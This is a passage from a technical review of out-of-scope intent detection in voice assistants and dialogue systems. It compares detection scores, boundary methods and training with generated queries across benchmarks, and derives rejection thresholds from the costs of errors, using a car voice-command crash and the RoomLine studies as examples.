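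Researchers know about these faults but mostly keep using the datasets. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism of BANKING77 but keeps the original labels so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) uses CLINC150 and the even older ATIS. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests its method on CLINC150, BANKING77 and a set of programming questions, and splits each dataset again into training, validation and test queries. If the new split is random, it no longer keeps each worker's queries together, as Larson and colleagues had taken care to do.

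Some datasets have also become too easy. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that 32 of 41 models scored above 80 percent on SNIPS, which has only seven intents. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4 percent there but did very poorly elsewhere.

### How much real traffic is out of scope

Recall and FPR95 give the share of out-of-scope queries that a system accepts, but the number of misunderstandings also depends on how many such queries arrive. At an FPR95 of 27.2 percent, a system that receives 1,000 queries accepts about 14 out-of-scope ones if 5 percent of the traffic is out of scope, and 136 if half of it is.

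Published shares of out-of-scope queries vary widely, and none directly estimates the share in all traffic. Out-of-scope queries make up 18 percent of CLINC150's test set, but Larson and colleagues chose that number. HINT3's 42 to 72 percent comes from real users, but it counts supported requests in mixed languages as out of scope and covers only first messages. In *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, Chen, Sagar and colleagues (2019) at Apple call out-of-domain requests common. They report that such requests made up 44 percent of one sample of Siri's traffic, which consisted of requests on which the classifier was especially uncertain. When they picked requests that resembled known errors, about 22 percent were out of domain.

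The most recent field data come from a German-language smartwatch assistant, mainly for people between 60 and 90. For *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) collected the inputs that the assistant rejected for low confidence over six months in 2024 and 2025. Rejections made up 6 to 7 percent of all requests. After removing duplicates and replies given in the middle of a dialogue, they labelled the remaining 3,030 inputs by hand.

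| Rejected input | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not meant for the assistant (background speech, television, accidental activation) | 2,138 | 70.6% |
| Clear request that the assistant supports | 731 | 24.1% |
| Clear request that it doesn't support | 103 | 3.4% |
| Unclear or multiple requests | 58 | 1.9% |

Most of the inputs this system rejected weren't requests, and CLINC150 and BANKING77 contain no similar inputs. Among the clear requests it rejected, about seven were supported for every one that wasn't. Removing duplicates changes these proportions somewhat. When Schneider and colleagues ran a classifier on all 7,857 rejected inputs, the main difference was a larger share of unintended inputs.

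The 3.4 percent figure doesn't establish that users rarely ask this assistant for things it can't do, because the data contain only rejected inputs. Users may make fewer unsupported requests than users of most assistants, since this one answers general knowledge questions. But the figure could also be this low because the assistant accepted most unsupported requests and acted on them, which would leave them out of the data. Telling these cases apart would require labeling a random sample of all requests, including those the assistant accepted.

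## Detecting out-of-scope queries

Most detectors let an ordinary classifier pick an intent and then decide whether to act on it. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Compute a score for the query that should be high for in-scope queries and low for out-of-scope ones.
2. Compare the score with a threshold t, which developers usually choose on validation data.
3. Accept the query if its score is at least t, and reject it otherwise.

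Some scores are distances. For these the comparison runs the other way, and the system rejects a query whose distance is too large.

Developers who have no out-of-scope examples can set t so that the system accepts a fixed share of in-scope validation queries, such as 95 percent. If they have both in-scope and out-of-scope examples, they can balance the two errors, ideally according to how much harm each one does. A threshold chosen without any data can fail completely. *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of plain confidence with a threshold of 0.5. On SNIPS, with about a quarter of the seven intents (about two) kept as known, the detector got an F1 score of 0.0 on the rest. The higher of two probabilities can't be below 0.5, so the detector could never reject a query. The F1 score was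 also 0.0 on CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known. With more than two known intents, the highest probability can be below 0.5, so the classifier must have given almost every unknown query a confidence above that.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, max p_k, which is the confidence used in earlier sections. Its main weakness is that it can be high even when the evidence for every intent is poor.

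Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + ... + p_m log p_m)

The entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities is zero when one intent has all the probability and highest when every intent has the same share, so the system rejects queries with high entropy. Suppose a classifier with 150 intents gives its first choice a probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the other 149 intents share it equally, the entropy is 3.2. The largest probability is the same in both cases, but the system is more likely to reject the second query because its entropy is higher. That seems sensible, because a query that fits two intents equally well may fall where two supported requests overlap.

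*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) lists a related score, the distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution. If this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it equals log m − H, so it ranks queries exactly as entropy does.

Entropy can't recover what the softmax function has already removed. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore went back to the raw scores z_k and defined the energy of an input as

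E(x) = −T log(exp(z_1/T) + ... + exp(z_m/T))

With T = 1, the negative energy is the log-sum-exp of the scores. It lies between the highest score and the highest score plus log m, so it rises and falls with the overall level of evidence. The system rejects queries whose negative energy is too low. For the three sets of scores used earlier to illustrate softmax, the values are:

| Scores for three intents | Largest probability | Entropy | Log-sum-exp |
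|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 2.24 |
| (−3, −5, −5) | 0.79 | 0.67 | −2.76 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 0.03 | 6.00 |

Only the log-sum-exp separates the first row from the second.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how energy and confidence are related:

log(max p_k) = max z_k + E(x)

In-scope inputs tend to have a higher top score and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel. In an image classifier example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image got a confidence of 1.0 and an unfamiliar one 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

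The same identity shows only that the energy and softmax scores differ, but *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) presents it as a proof that energy works better for intents. Which score better separates in-scope from out-of-scope queries depends on the data.

Liu and colleagues' own tests used images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, energy reduced the average FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when 95 percent of familiar ones are accepted, from 51.0 to 33.0 percent. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 and fell on two of the six test sets.

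The difference is even smaller for intent detection. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* compares the two scores using RoBERTa with five training examples per intent. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 95.0 for energy and 94.1 for the largest probability. On SNIPS, it was 88.9 for energy and 89.3 for the largest probability, though the results there varied by several points from run to run.

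One reason to expect only a modest gain is that the training loss, like the confidence, depends only on the gaps between the scores, not on their overall level. If the scores could move freely, a small training step on a query would change its log-sum-exp in proportion to p_y − Σ p_k², where y is the correct intent. This is positive when the correct intent has the highest score and a probability below 1. Training therefore tends to raise the level indirectly for known queries, but the loss doesn't keep it low for other queries. "Turn on the Bluetooth please" may still get a high log-sum-exp, and "erase reservation" a low one.

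ODIN is a detector that changes the temperature and adds small perturbations before taking the largest probability. Dividing every score by a temperature T can change which of two queries has the higher confidence. For large T, approximately,

max p_k ≈ (1/m) · (1 + (max z_k − average z_k)/T)

so the top score now competes with the average of all the scores instead of mostly with its closest rival. Compare scores of (4, 3, −4) for one query and (3, 1, 1) for another. At T = 1, the first query has the lower confidence, 0.73 against 0.79. At T = 10 it has the higher one, 0.42 against 0.38.

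### Distances between encodings

A detector can also ignore the intents' scores and measure how far the encoding h is from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is

d(x) = min over intents c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where μ_c is the centroid of intent c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how in-scope encodings vary around their centroids. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to the directions in which in-scope queries hardly vary.

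Suppose the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another. A query that is 2 units from the centroid in the first direction has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. A query that is 1 unit away in the second direction has a distance of 1²/0.04 = 25. The first query would look more unusual by Euclidean distance.

The advantage of the Mahalanobis distance over the Euclidean distance depends on the encoder. Podolskiy and colleagues found it far better with RoBERTa, while Xu and colleagues found little difference with an LSTM, an older type of network. With half the intents known, the two distances gave the LSTM F1 scores of 84.4 and 84.2 percent on the unknown intents in CLINC150. On the ATIS air travel queries, the Euclidean distance scored higher, at 75.4 percent against 72.8.

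Podolskiy and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the known intents improves detection, which is nearly the opposite of the claim in the title of *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. Both could be true of different inputs. Fine-tuning on intents probably sharpens the differences between requests but weakens the features, such as genre and style, that would help detect a background shift.

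*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection* shows that the Mahalanobis distance fails when there are few training examples because they give a poor estimate of the covariance matrix. A covariance matrix computed from n encodings has a rank of at most n − 1. RoBERTa's encodings have 768 numbers, so with fewer than 769 examples the matrix has no inverse and the software has to use an approximation. To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of 12 intents. The AUROC was 85.0 when they computed the covariance from those 60 queries. It rose to 98.9 when they kept the same network but computed the covariance from about 30,000 queries, which shows that the encodings were good enough.

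A developer with 60 queries can't use 30,000, but can "shrink" the matrix by mixing it with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α · v · I

Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix, and α was 0.1 in the experiments. The added term gives every direction some variance, so the inverse exists. In the main five-example tests, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85.1 to 94.4 on the same 12 intents and from 76.6 to 90.2 on SNIPS. On CLINC150 with ten examples per intent (1,500 in total), it made no difference.

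Nearest-neighbour detectors don't need a covariance matrix. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the usual score as the distance from an encoding to its k-th nearest neighbour. If the three training queries closest to a new query are at distances of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, the score is 0.2 with k = 1 and 1.1 with k = 3. A larger k can reduce the effect of a stray or mislabelled example that happens to be closest, but it can cause a false rejection when the training data contain only one or two examples of an unusual wording. No choice of k helps if the encoder places an unsupported request among the training queries for a supported intent.

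All these distances depend heavily on the encoder. *BED* (Owen, Ahmed and Kumar, 2023), a paper from the chatbot company Yellow.ai, compares the same detectors on several encoders. On one test set, the distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 89.8 with BERT and 96.8 with MPNet, an encoder already trained on over a billion pairs of texts. The researchers then fine-tuned MPNet to place queries with the same intent close together and others far apart. The Mahalanobis distance then reached 98.8, and five of the other seven scores reached 98.6.

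### A separate yes-or-no decision for each intent

*DOC* replaces softmax with one sigmoid function per class:

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Each sigmoid learns to separate its own class from the other known classes. The outputs don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low. For the scores (−3, −5, −5), the highest sigmoid output is 0.05, whereas the highest softmax output is 0.79. The system rejects an input when every s_k is below its threshold t_k, and otherwise returns the class with the highest output.

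The default threshold of 0.5 leaves a wide gap between the boundary and the training examples of a class, and unfamiliar inputs can fall into this gap. DOC therefore sets t_k from the spread of the outputs:

1. Take the outputs s_k for the training examples of class k, for example 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90.
2. Mirror them around 1, which adds 1.02, 1.05 and 1.10.
3. Compute the standard deviation σ around 1, which is 0.066 here.
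4. Set t_k to 1 − 3σ or 0.5, whichever is higher. Here it is 0.80.

When 5 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts were known, these thresholds raised the average F1 score from 75.9 to 82.3 percent. When 15 were known, they lowered it from 87.4 to 86.2 percent because the stricter boundaries rejected more posts on known topics. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) likewise reports that the fitted thresholds greatly improve rejection but may worsen classification of the known classes.

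The training data still limit a sigmoid, because its negative examples are all queries for other known intents. A *wifi_on* sigmoid trained with only alarm and torch requests as negatives was not trained to give the Bluetooth request a low output.

Zheng and colleagues compared most of these scores using the same convolutional network. The first figure in each cell is the AUROC and the second is FPR95, the share of out-of-scope queries accepted when the system accepts 95 percent of in-scope ones.

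| Score | CLINC150 | Phone requests similar to supported ones | Chitchat and nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 92.9 / 39.7 | 72.7 / 77.8 | 88.4 / 52.3 |
| Entropy | 92.8 / 31.9 | 72.9 / 88.2 | 89.0 / 37.6 |
| ODIN | 95.1 / 26.0 | 72.9 / 77.6 | 90.3 / 37.9 |
| Euclidean distance to nearest class | 93.3 / 33.9 | 67.9 / 76.9 | 89.4 / 36.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.1 / 91.9 | 45.7 / 95.0 | 73.9 / 74.0 |
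| DOC | 94.2 / 30.0 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 93.0 / 35.4 |

The choice of score matters a good deal on CLINC150 and on chitchat. On unsupported phone requests that resemble supported ones, no score has an AUROC above 73. With every score, a threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests also accepts more than three quarters of these unsupported ones (FPR95).

The AUROC of 67.1 in the Mahalanobis row is hard to explain. Podolskiy and colleagues got 95.2 on CLINC150 with the same distance, using their own convolutional network modelled on Zheng and colleagues' design. A difference that large probably comes from the implementation, so the row isn't good evidence against the method.

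### An explicit out-of-scope class

The methods above leave the training data unchanged. A developer who has collected some unsupported queries can instead train the classifier with an extra class for them. Qian and colleagues found that such a class can miss most queries that differ from its training examples.

A classifier with an extra out-of-scope class can still assign an out-of-scope query to a known intent, because the loss only requires the extra class to score highest on the out-of-scope examples in the training set. For other queries, any class might score highest. Suppose a phone assistant's out-of-scope examples are all about cooking and football. The model can separate them from the known intents using words like "recipe" and "score". Neither word occurs in "Turn on the Bluetooth please", so the model still assigns that request to a known intent.

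Adding more examples has its own drawback. Xu and colleagues trained an extra class on 2,000 and then 4,000 labelled out-of-scope queries, and compared it with their Mahalanobis detector, which used none.

| Method | Intents known | F1 on known intents | F1 on unknown intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 2,000 examples | 50% | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| Extra class, 4,000 examples | 50% | 44.9 | 77.7 |
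| Mahalanobis distance | 50% | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Extra class, 2,000 examples | 75% | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| Extra class, 4,000 examples | 75% | 46.1 | 78.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75% | 79.6 | 65.7 |

Doubling the examples improved detection by 10 to 12 points but lowered performance on the known intents by almost 20 points. Presumably the extra class had become so much larger than any single intent that the classifier chose it whenever a query was unclear. Giving the extra class less weight in training might reduce this effect. Larson and colleagues' extra class was no larger than any of their intents, and their BERT classifier stayed accurate on in-scope queries.

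### Boundaries around each intent

Ordinary intent regions extend without limit, so one alternative is to enclose each intent in a bounded region and reject any query that falls outside all of these regions. ADB, the method Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) propose in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, first trains an ordinary classifier on the known intents. It then places a sphere around the centroid of each intent and learns the radius.

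*Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) explains how training sets the radius of each intent's sphere. Training queries outside the sphere push its boundary outwards, because the system would reject them, while those inside pull it inwards, because unused space could admit unsupported queries. If every query pushes or pulls with the same force, the radius settles at the median distance from the sphere's centre, leaving half of the intent's training queries outside. Neither adjustment uses out-of-scope examples, so the sphere's size depends only on how widely the known queries are spread.

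Owen and colleagues compared ADB with other detectors. Using BERT, ADB had an F1 score of 73.2 percent on out-of-scope queries, and the next best detector scored 60.9 percent.

A single sphere is a poor fit if people express an intent in several distinct ways. A region around both "wake me up at six" and "set an alarm for six" may also include unsupported requests that lie between them. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) therefore divides each intent into clusters:

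1. MiniLM, a small pre-trained encoder with 22 million parameters, encodes each training query. The method doesn't train it any further.
2. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, splits the queries of each intent into two clusters.
3. Each cluster gets a radius r = μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its queries' distances from the centre. These are Mahalanobis distances in a simplified form that treats each number in the encoding separately.
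4. For a new query, the system divides its distance from each centre by that cluster's radius and takes the smallest result. It accepts the query if this is at most 1.

Accepted queries go on to two further stages, which choose a domain and then an intent.

The value of λ was 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other two datasets. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 69 percent of a cluster's own training queries would lie inside the boundary at λ = 0.5, and 84 percent at λ = 1. A query outside its own cluster's boundary may still fall inside another cluster's, so the share of rejected queries is lower than the remaining 31 and 16 percent.

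The main rival in the tests was DA-ADB, an improved version of ADB that also trains the encoder with distances in mind. The researchers hid some intents and treated them as out of scope. These are the F1 scores with three quarters of the intents known:

| Dataset | Out of scope: multi-cluster | Out of scope: DA-ADB | Known intents: multi-cluster | Known intents: DA-ADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 66.3 | 88.4 |
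| StackOverflow | 75.6 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| BANKING77 | 86.5 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 85.9 |

The multi-cluster method had the best out-of-scope F1 score on every dataset and at every share of known intents. But its score on the known intents was below DA-ADB's in eight of the nine comparisons. The researchers also set λ using some out-of-scope queries, which ADB doesn't need.

They blame the later stages for the weaker classification and suggest replacing them. The BANKING77 figures support this. If a quarter of the test queries were out of scope, an out-of-scope F1 score of 86.5 percent means that the boundary step rejected at most about a tenth of the in-scope queries. Given the overall accuracy of 77.8 percent, the later stages must have assigned roughly a fifth of the in-scope queries to a wrong known intent. The boundary step rejects out-of-scope queries well, so it might still be useful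 with a better classifier after it.

A larger encoder made the boundary step worse. With half the intents in CLINC150 known, replacing MiniLM with SmolLM, a language model with 135 million parameters, lowered the out-of-scope F1 score from 92.0 to 78.7.

### Training for uncertainty

Another approach keeps the original intents but trains the classifier to be unsure about unsupported queries. Zheng and colleagues use the loss

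L = L_ce + α L_ent

where L_ce is the usual cross-entropy on in-scope queries and L_ent is the average of −H over out-of-scope ones. Minimising −H makes the entropy as high as possible, which for 150 intents means giving each a probability of 1/150. They set α to 1 and found that other values made little difference. At run time, the system rejects queries by their largest probability, as before.

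Liu and colleagues propose a similar term for energy, which penalises in-scope inputs with energy above one limit and out-of-scope inputs with energy below another. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this widens the energy gap directly, without forcing the probabilities to be uniform. In the CIFAR-10 tests, training with this term reduced FPR95 to 3.3 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for training towards uniform probabilities.

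Both terms need out-of-scope examples, so they could fail in the same way as an extra class. Zheng and colleagues generate the examples. They want sentences that resemble supported requests but express none of the known intents, because these are the hardest to detect. Earlier generators produced images or lists of numbers, which a program can adjust by tiny amounts. Words can't be adjusted this way, so they generate numerical codes and decode these into sentences.

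The generator has three parts:

1. An autoencoder learns to turn sentences into codes and back. Its encoder maps a training query to a code z, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the query from z plus some random noise. Because of the noise, codes near z also decode to similar sentences, so the space between known queries becomes usable.
2. An adversarial pair of networks learns to produce new codes. The generator turns random noise into a fake code, while the discriminator learns to give real codes higher values than fake ones. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator's value for its codes rises. Over many rounds, this moves the fake codes towards the region where real queries lie.
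3. An auxiliary classifier keeps the generated sentences from expressing a known intent. It learns to predict the intent of sentences that the decoder has reconstructed from real codes. It then classifies the sentences decoded from fake codes, and the generator gets a second loss, −H, which is lowest when the classifier gives every intent the same probability.

The generator's adversarial loss favours sentences that look like supported requests, while its entropy loss favours sentences whose intent the auxiliary classifier can't identify. Together, the two losses should lead the generator to produce sentences just outside the known intents.

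The gradient of the entropy loss has to pass back through the decoded sentence to reach the generator, but choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient. Zheng and colleagues therefore replace each chosen word with an average of all the words' vectors, weighted by the decoder's probabilities. During training, they gradually sharpen these probabilities until each average is close to a single word's vector.

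Once the generator is ready, it produces as many sentences as there are in-scope training queries, and the actual intent classifier is then trained with the combined loss L. Sentences generated for CLINC150 include "Please obtain French" and "What meetings can I schedule there". They combine familiar phrases more or less grammatically, but no one checked that each sentence falls outside the 150 intents.

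### What the generated queries achieve

Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of the generator. For the second, they also trained the autoencoder and the discriminator on unlabelled queries: 10,000 in-scope and 250 out-of-scope queries for CLINC150, and 20,000 utterances from user logs for the phone assistant. For comparison, they also applied the entropy term to in-scope queries with about half the words replaced at random. The table again gives AUROC and FPR95.

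| Training | CLINC150 | Phone requests similar to supported ones | Chitchat and nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no entropy term | 92.86 / 39.72 | 72.66 / 77.79 | 88.41 / 52.30 |
| Entropy term, random word replacement | 94.01 / 34.04 | 73.24 / 77.88 | 96.28 / 19.23 |
| Entropy term, generated queries | 95.41 / 25.00 | 73.83 / 76.17 | 98.53 / 7.70 |
| Entropy term, generator with unlabelled data | 95.83 / 23.70 | 75.86 / 71.67 | 98.60 / 7.64 |

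The best version detects far queries much better but makes little difference to near ones. Of 1,200 test queries of each type, the number accepted at FPR95 fell from about 628 to 92 for far queries (chitchat and nonsense) and from about 933 to 860 for near queries (phone requests). The classifier's accuracy on supported queries did not fall, and on CLINC150 it rose slightly, from 92.6 to 93.3 percent.

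This is a little surprising, since the generator was supposed to produce near queries. The labels may be the reason. The auxiliary classifier steered the generator away from sentences that clearly belonged to one of the phone assistant's domains, but a request for a removed intent usually belongs to one, so the generated sentences were unlike the near queries in the test. Unlabelled logs helped more here than on the other test sets, perhaps because they contained real requests of this kind.

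Even crude examples help with far queries. Random word replacement accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in accepted chitchat and nonsense. On CLINC150, the generator without unlabelled data had an FPR95 of 25.0, only slightly better than the 26.0 for ODIN, which needs no generated queries or retraining.

Unlabelled data can also make detection worse. When Zheng and colleagues applied the entropy term directly to the unlabelled queries, the AUROC on the similar-looking phone requests fell to 33.7, well below chance. User logs probably consist mostly of supported requests, so this training made the classifier less confident on the queries it should accept.

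A better encoder has since improved results on CLINC150 more than the generator did. Podolskiy and colleagues' convolutional network, with plain confidence as the score, had an FPR95 of 24.4, almost the same as Zheng and colleagues' best model. RoBERTa reduced the FPR95 to 12.5 with plain confidence and to 7.3 with the Mahalanobis distance.

Out-of-scope queries that resembled a known intent remained a problem even with RoBERTa. In Podolskiy and colleagues' tests on SNIPS, the Mahalanobis distance gave an average FPR95 of 11.2, but the standard deviation was 10.5 because the result depended on which intents they had removed. Detection was much worse when the system kept the intent for finding film screenings and had to reject requests from the related intent for finding creative works. The researchers suggest that the remaining intents gave the classifier too little information to learn the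 limits of the film-screening intent.

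## What each error costs and where to set the threshold

The best rejection threshold depends on how much worse a misunderstanding is than a rejection. Researchers estimated that a misunderstanding was roughly twice as bad in two telephone systems. In a moving car, the difference can be far greater.

### When a wrong intent does serious harm

Zheng and colleagues warn that accepting an unsupported input and carrying out an undesired command may cause "catastrophic failure", particularly in robots and self-driving cars. Their experiments don't test this, because they measure only detection and involve no robots or cars. In their Bluetooth example, a mistake would probably make the phone change some other setting.

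For an accepted out-of-scope query to do serious harm, other things have to be true as well:

- The intent triggers an action.
- Nothing stops the action first, such as a confirmation question or a rule that blocks it in the current situation.
- The action does its harm before anyone can undo it.

There seems to be no confirmed case of an out-of-scope query causing serious harm in this way. The closest is a car crash in China on 25 February 2026, described in Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The driver of a Lynk & Co car asked the voice assistant to turn off the interior reading lights, but the car turned off its headlights and hit a highway guardrail. CarNewsChina's *Car crashes after voice command kills headlights* (2026) reports that it was night and that the driver repeatedly asked for the lights back before the collision,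 but the system replied that it couldn't complete the operation. Internet Info Agency (2026) wrote that there were no reports of injuries.

All the conditions for harm seem to have been met, but none of these reports indicates that the request was out of scope. Turning off reading lights is an ordinary job for a car's assistant, so the system probably matched a supported request to the wrong command. A detector for out-of-scope queries might well have let it through. The crash shows that misunderstanding a request can be dangerous, which is a broader point than the one Zheng and colleagues make.

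The manufacturer, Lynk & Co, removed the action from voice control. It said in a statement quoted by Global Times that drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that owners of other electric cars then tried similar commands. Their cars mostly blocked direct requests to turn off the headlights, but some models obeyed vaguer requests about all the lights. Those models needed to block the action however it was requested, but they seem to have blocked only certain wordings.

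Failing to act can also do damage, as when the driver asked for the headlights back. *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后* (Huang, 2026), an article on faulty voice assistants in Chinese cars, describes a milder case. A ride-hailing driver in Hainan repeatedly told his car to close the sunroof during heavy rain, a clear request that the car presumably supported. The assistant didn't respond, and rain soaked the interior before he closed the roof by hand. An engineer blamed the noise of the rain and wind, among other things.

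### What errors cost in a room-booking system

Bohus and Rudnicky estimated the cost of each error from 205 RoomLine calls. They fitted a logistic regression, which relates the share of turns with each kind of error to the probability P that the caller completed the booking task:

log(P / (1 − P)) = 5.28 − 7.41 F_non − 16.62 F_mis

F_non is the share of turns that were non-understandings, and F_mis is the share that were misunderstandings. If both are 10 percent, the right-hand side is 5.28 − 0.74 − 1.66 = 2.88, which corresponds to a 95 percent chance of success.

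| Non-understandings | Misunderstandings | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 95% |
| 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | 39% |

The ratio of the two coefficients is 2.24, so by this measure a misunderstanding is a little more than twice as harmful as a non-understanding. Developers already had a rule of thumb that it is twice as harmful. Bohus gives the usual justification, that the user needs at least one later turn to correct the wrong information.

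Non-understandings appeared more harmful in a simpler model that left out misunderstandings. In that model, raising their rate from 10 to 30 percent lowered predicted success from 90 to 52 percent. Calls with many errors of one kind probably had many of the other too, so the simpler model's estimate for non-understandings included some of the harm done by misunderstandings.

The ratio of 2.24 is a rough estimate. If the estimation errors in the two coefficients were independent, its standard error would be about 0.7, so a true value of 1.5 or 3 would be unsurprising. The estimate also comes from one system in which most errors were mishearings. The regression can't show that the system's errors caused the failures, since a heavy accent or a difficult task could produce both.

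Bohus and Rudnicky also excluded calls in which the caller was wrong about whether the task had succeeded. These would include any call in which RoomLine booked the wrong room and the caller hung up satisfied. If there were any, excluding them hides some of the most costly misunderstandings. The worst outcome the model can represent is a failed booking, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a crash.

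### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that the system's best interpretation is correct, C_mis the cost of a misunderstanding, and C_rej the cost of a rejection. Accepting the interpretation costs nothing if it is right and C_mis if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) C_mis. Rejecting it costs C_rej either way. The system should therefore accept if

(1 − p) C_mis < C_rej

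which is the same as

p > 1 − C_rej / C_mis

With RoomLine's ratio of 2.24, the threshold is 1 − 1/2.24 = 0.55. If a misunderstanding is 50 times as harmful as a rejection, the threshold is 0.98. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is zero and the system should accept everything, because a rejection always does the full harm and an acceptance does it only when it is wrong.

This assumes that a correct rejection costs as much as a false one. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) instead assumes that rejecting a wrong interpretation costs nothing, so the expected cost of a rejection is p C_rej and the threshold is C_mis / (C_mis + C_rej).

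| Cost of a misunderstanding relative to a rejection | Threshold if every rejection has a cost | Threshold if only false rejections do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two assumptions give very different thresholds when the costs are similar and almost the same threshold when a misunderstanding is far worse. For an out-of-scope query, the right assumption is probably somewhere between the two, because the user loses a turn but the system couldn't have done what they asked anyway.

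C_mis depends on the action the system is about to take. In the Lynk & Co car, that action was turning off the headlights, and doing so at night on a highway should require a threshold very close to 1. The threshold for turning off a reading light could be much lower. A single threshold for every intent is therefore too strict for some and too lax for others, but many developers have used one anyway. Bohus mentions arbitrary values such as 0.3, and a commercial speech recogniser from Nuance with a default of 45 on a scale of 0 to 100. Nuance strongly advised developers in the manual not to change that default.

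The rule also needs an accurate p, which a raw confidence score may not provide. *Making grounding decisions*, a chapter of Skantze's thesis with the same title as the paper, shows how to estimate p from the score. Skantze sorted the interpretations in a set of recorded dialogues into ten groups by score, found the proportion that were correct in each group, and fitted a curve to those proportions. The fit was almost perfect, though most scores lay near the middle of the range and so weren't very informative.

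A curve fitted only to in-scope queries will overstate p when out-of-scope queries arrive. Suppose that an in-scope query with a certain score has a probability s of being classified correctly, and that a share o of all queries with that score are out of scope. The system is always wrong if it accepts those, so

p = (1 − o) s

With the RoomLine ratio and s = 0.9, accepting is better as long as less than about 38 percent of the queries with that score are out of scope. With a cost ratio of 50, rejecting is better even at s = 1 if more than 2 percent of the queries with that score are out of scope. Since many out-of-scope queries get high scores, a confidence threshold is a weak safeguard for the most dangerous actions. Blocking the action or asking for confirmation is safer.

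### When the best threshold is zero

According to the thesis chapter, Bohus and Rudnicky found, surprisingly, that the best threshold was zero in many dialogue states. A dialogue state is a point in the conversation, such as the system's question about the start time. RoomLine had 71 states, too many to estimate separately, so in his thesis Bohus put them into three groups according to the kind of question the system had just asked. He then estimated how much each correct or wrong piece of information affected the chance of completing the task.

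| Kind of question | Value of a correct item | Cost of a wrong item | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Specific (such as the start time) | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.61 |

If a rejected item has neither value nor cost, the system should accept an item when p is above cost / (value + cost). This gives thresholds of 0.39 for open questions, 0.15 for yes-or-no questions and 0.58 for specific ones. Bohus found that the best threshold for specific questions was 0.61, close to the formula's result, but the best for open questions was zero.

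The confidence scores explain most of that gap. Bohus had trained the confidence model on calls to an earlier live version of RoomLine, in which people were exploring what the system could do. Long utterances in those calls were usually out of scope and led to misunderstandings, so the model learned to give them low scores. In the experiment, callers were given tasks, and their long utterances were mostly supported requests that the system had understood. The system wrongly rejected 17.4 percent of utterances after open questions, compared with about 2 percent elsewhere. By Bohus's estimates, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to zero would add 0.35 correct items and 0.15 wrong ones per turn, so about 70 percent of the information the system discarded was correct.

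A threshold of zero was best for open questions partly because the scores were poor and callers' long requests were rarely out of scope. On the earlier live calls, the same threshold would have accepted many out-of-scope requests. So the result doesn't support accepting everything in a system whose users often ask for things it can't do.

For yes-or-no questions, zero was barely better than any other threshold up to 0.6, because nearly all the answers got high scores. The estimated harm from wrong items in these first two groups is also very uncertain, with standard errors larger than the estimates. However, Bohus got the same best thresholds from each half of the data. He projected that the new thresholds would raise task success from 82.8 to 87.2 percent, but this figure comes from his model, and he notes that testing it would take another experiment.

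### Two readings of the Communicator study

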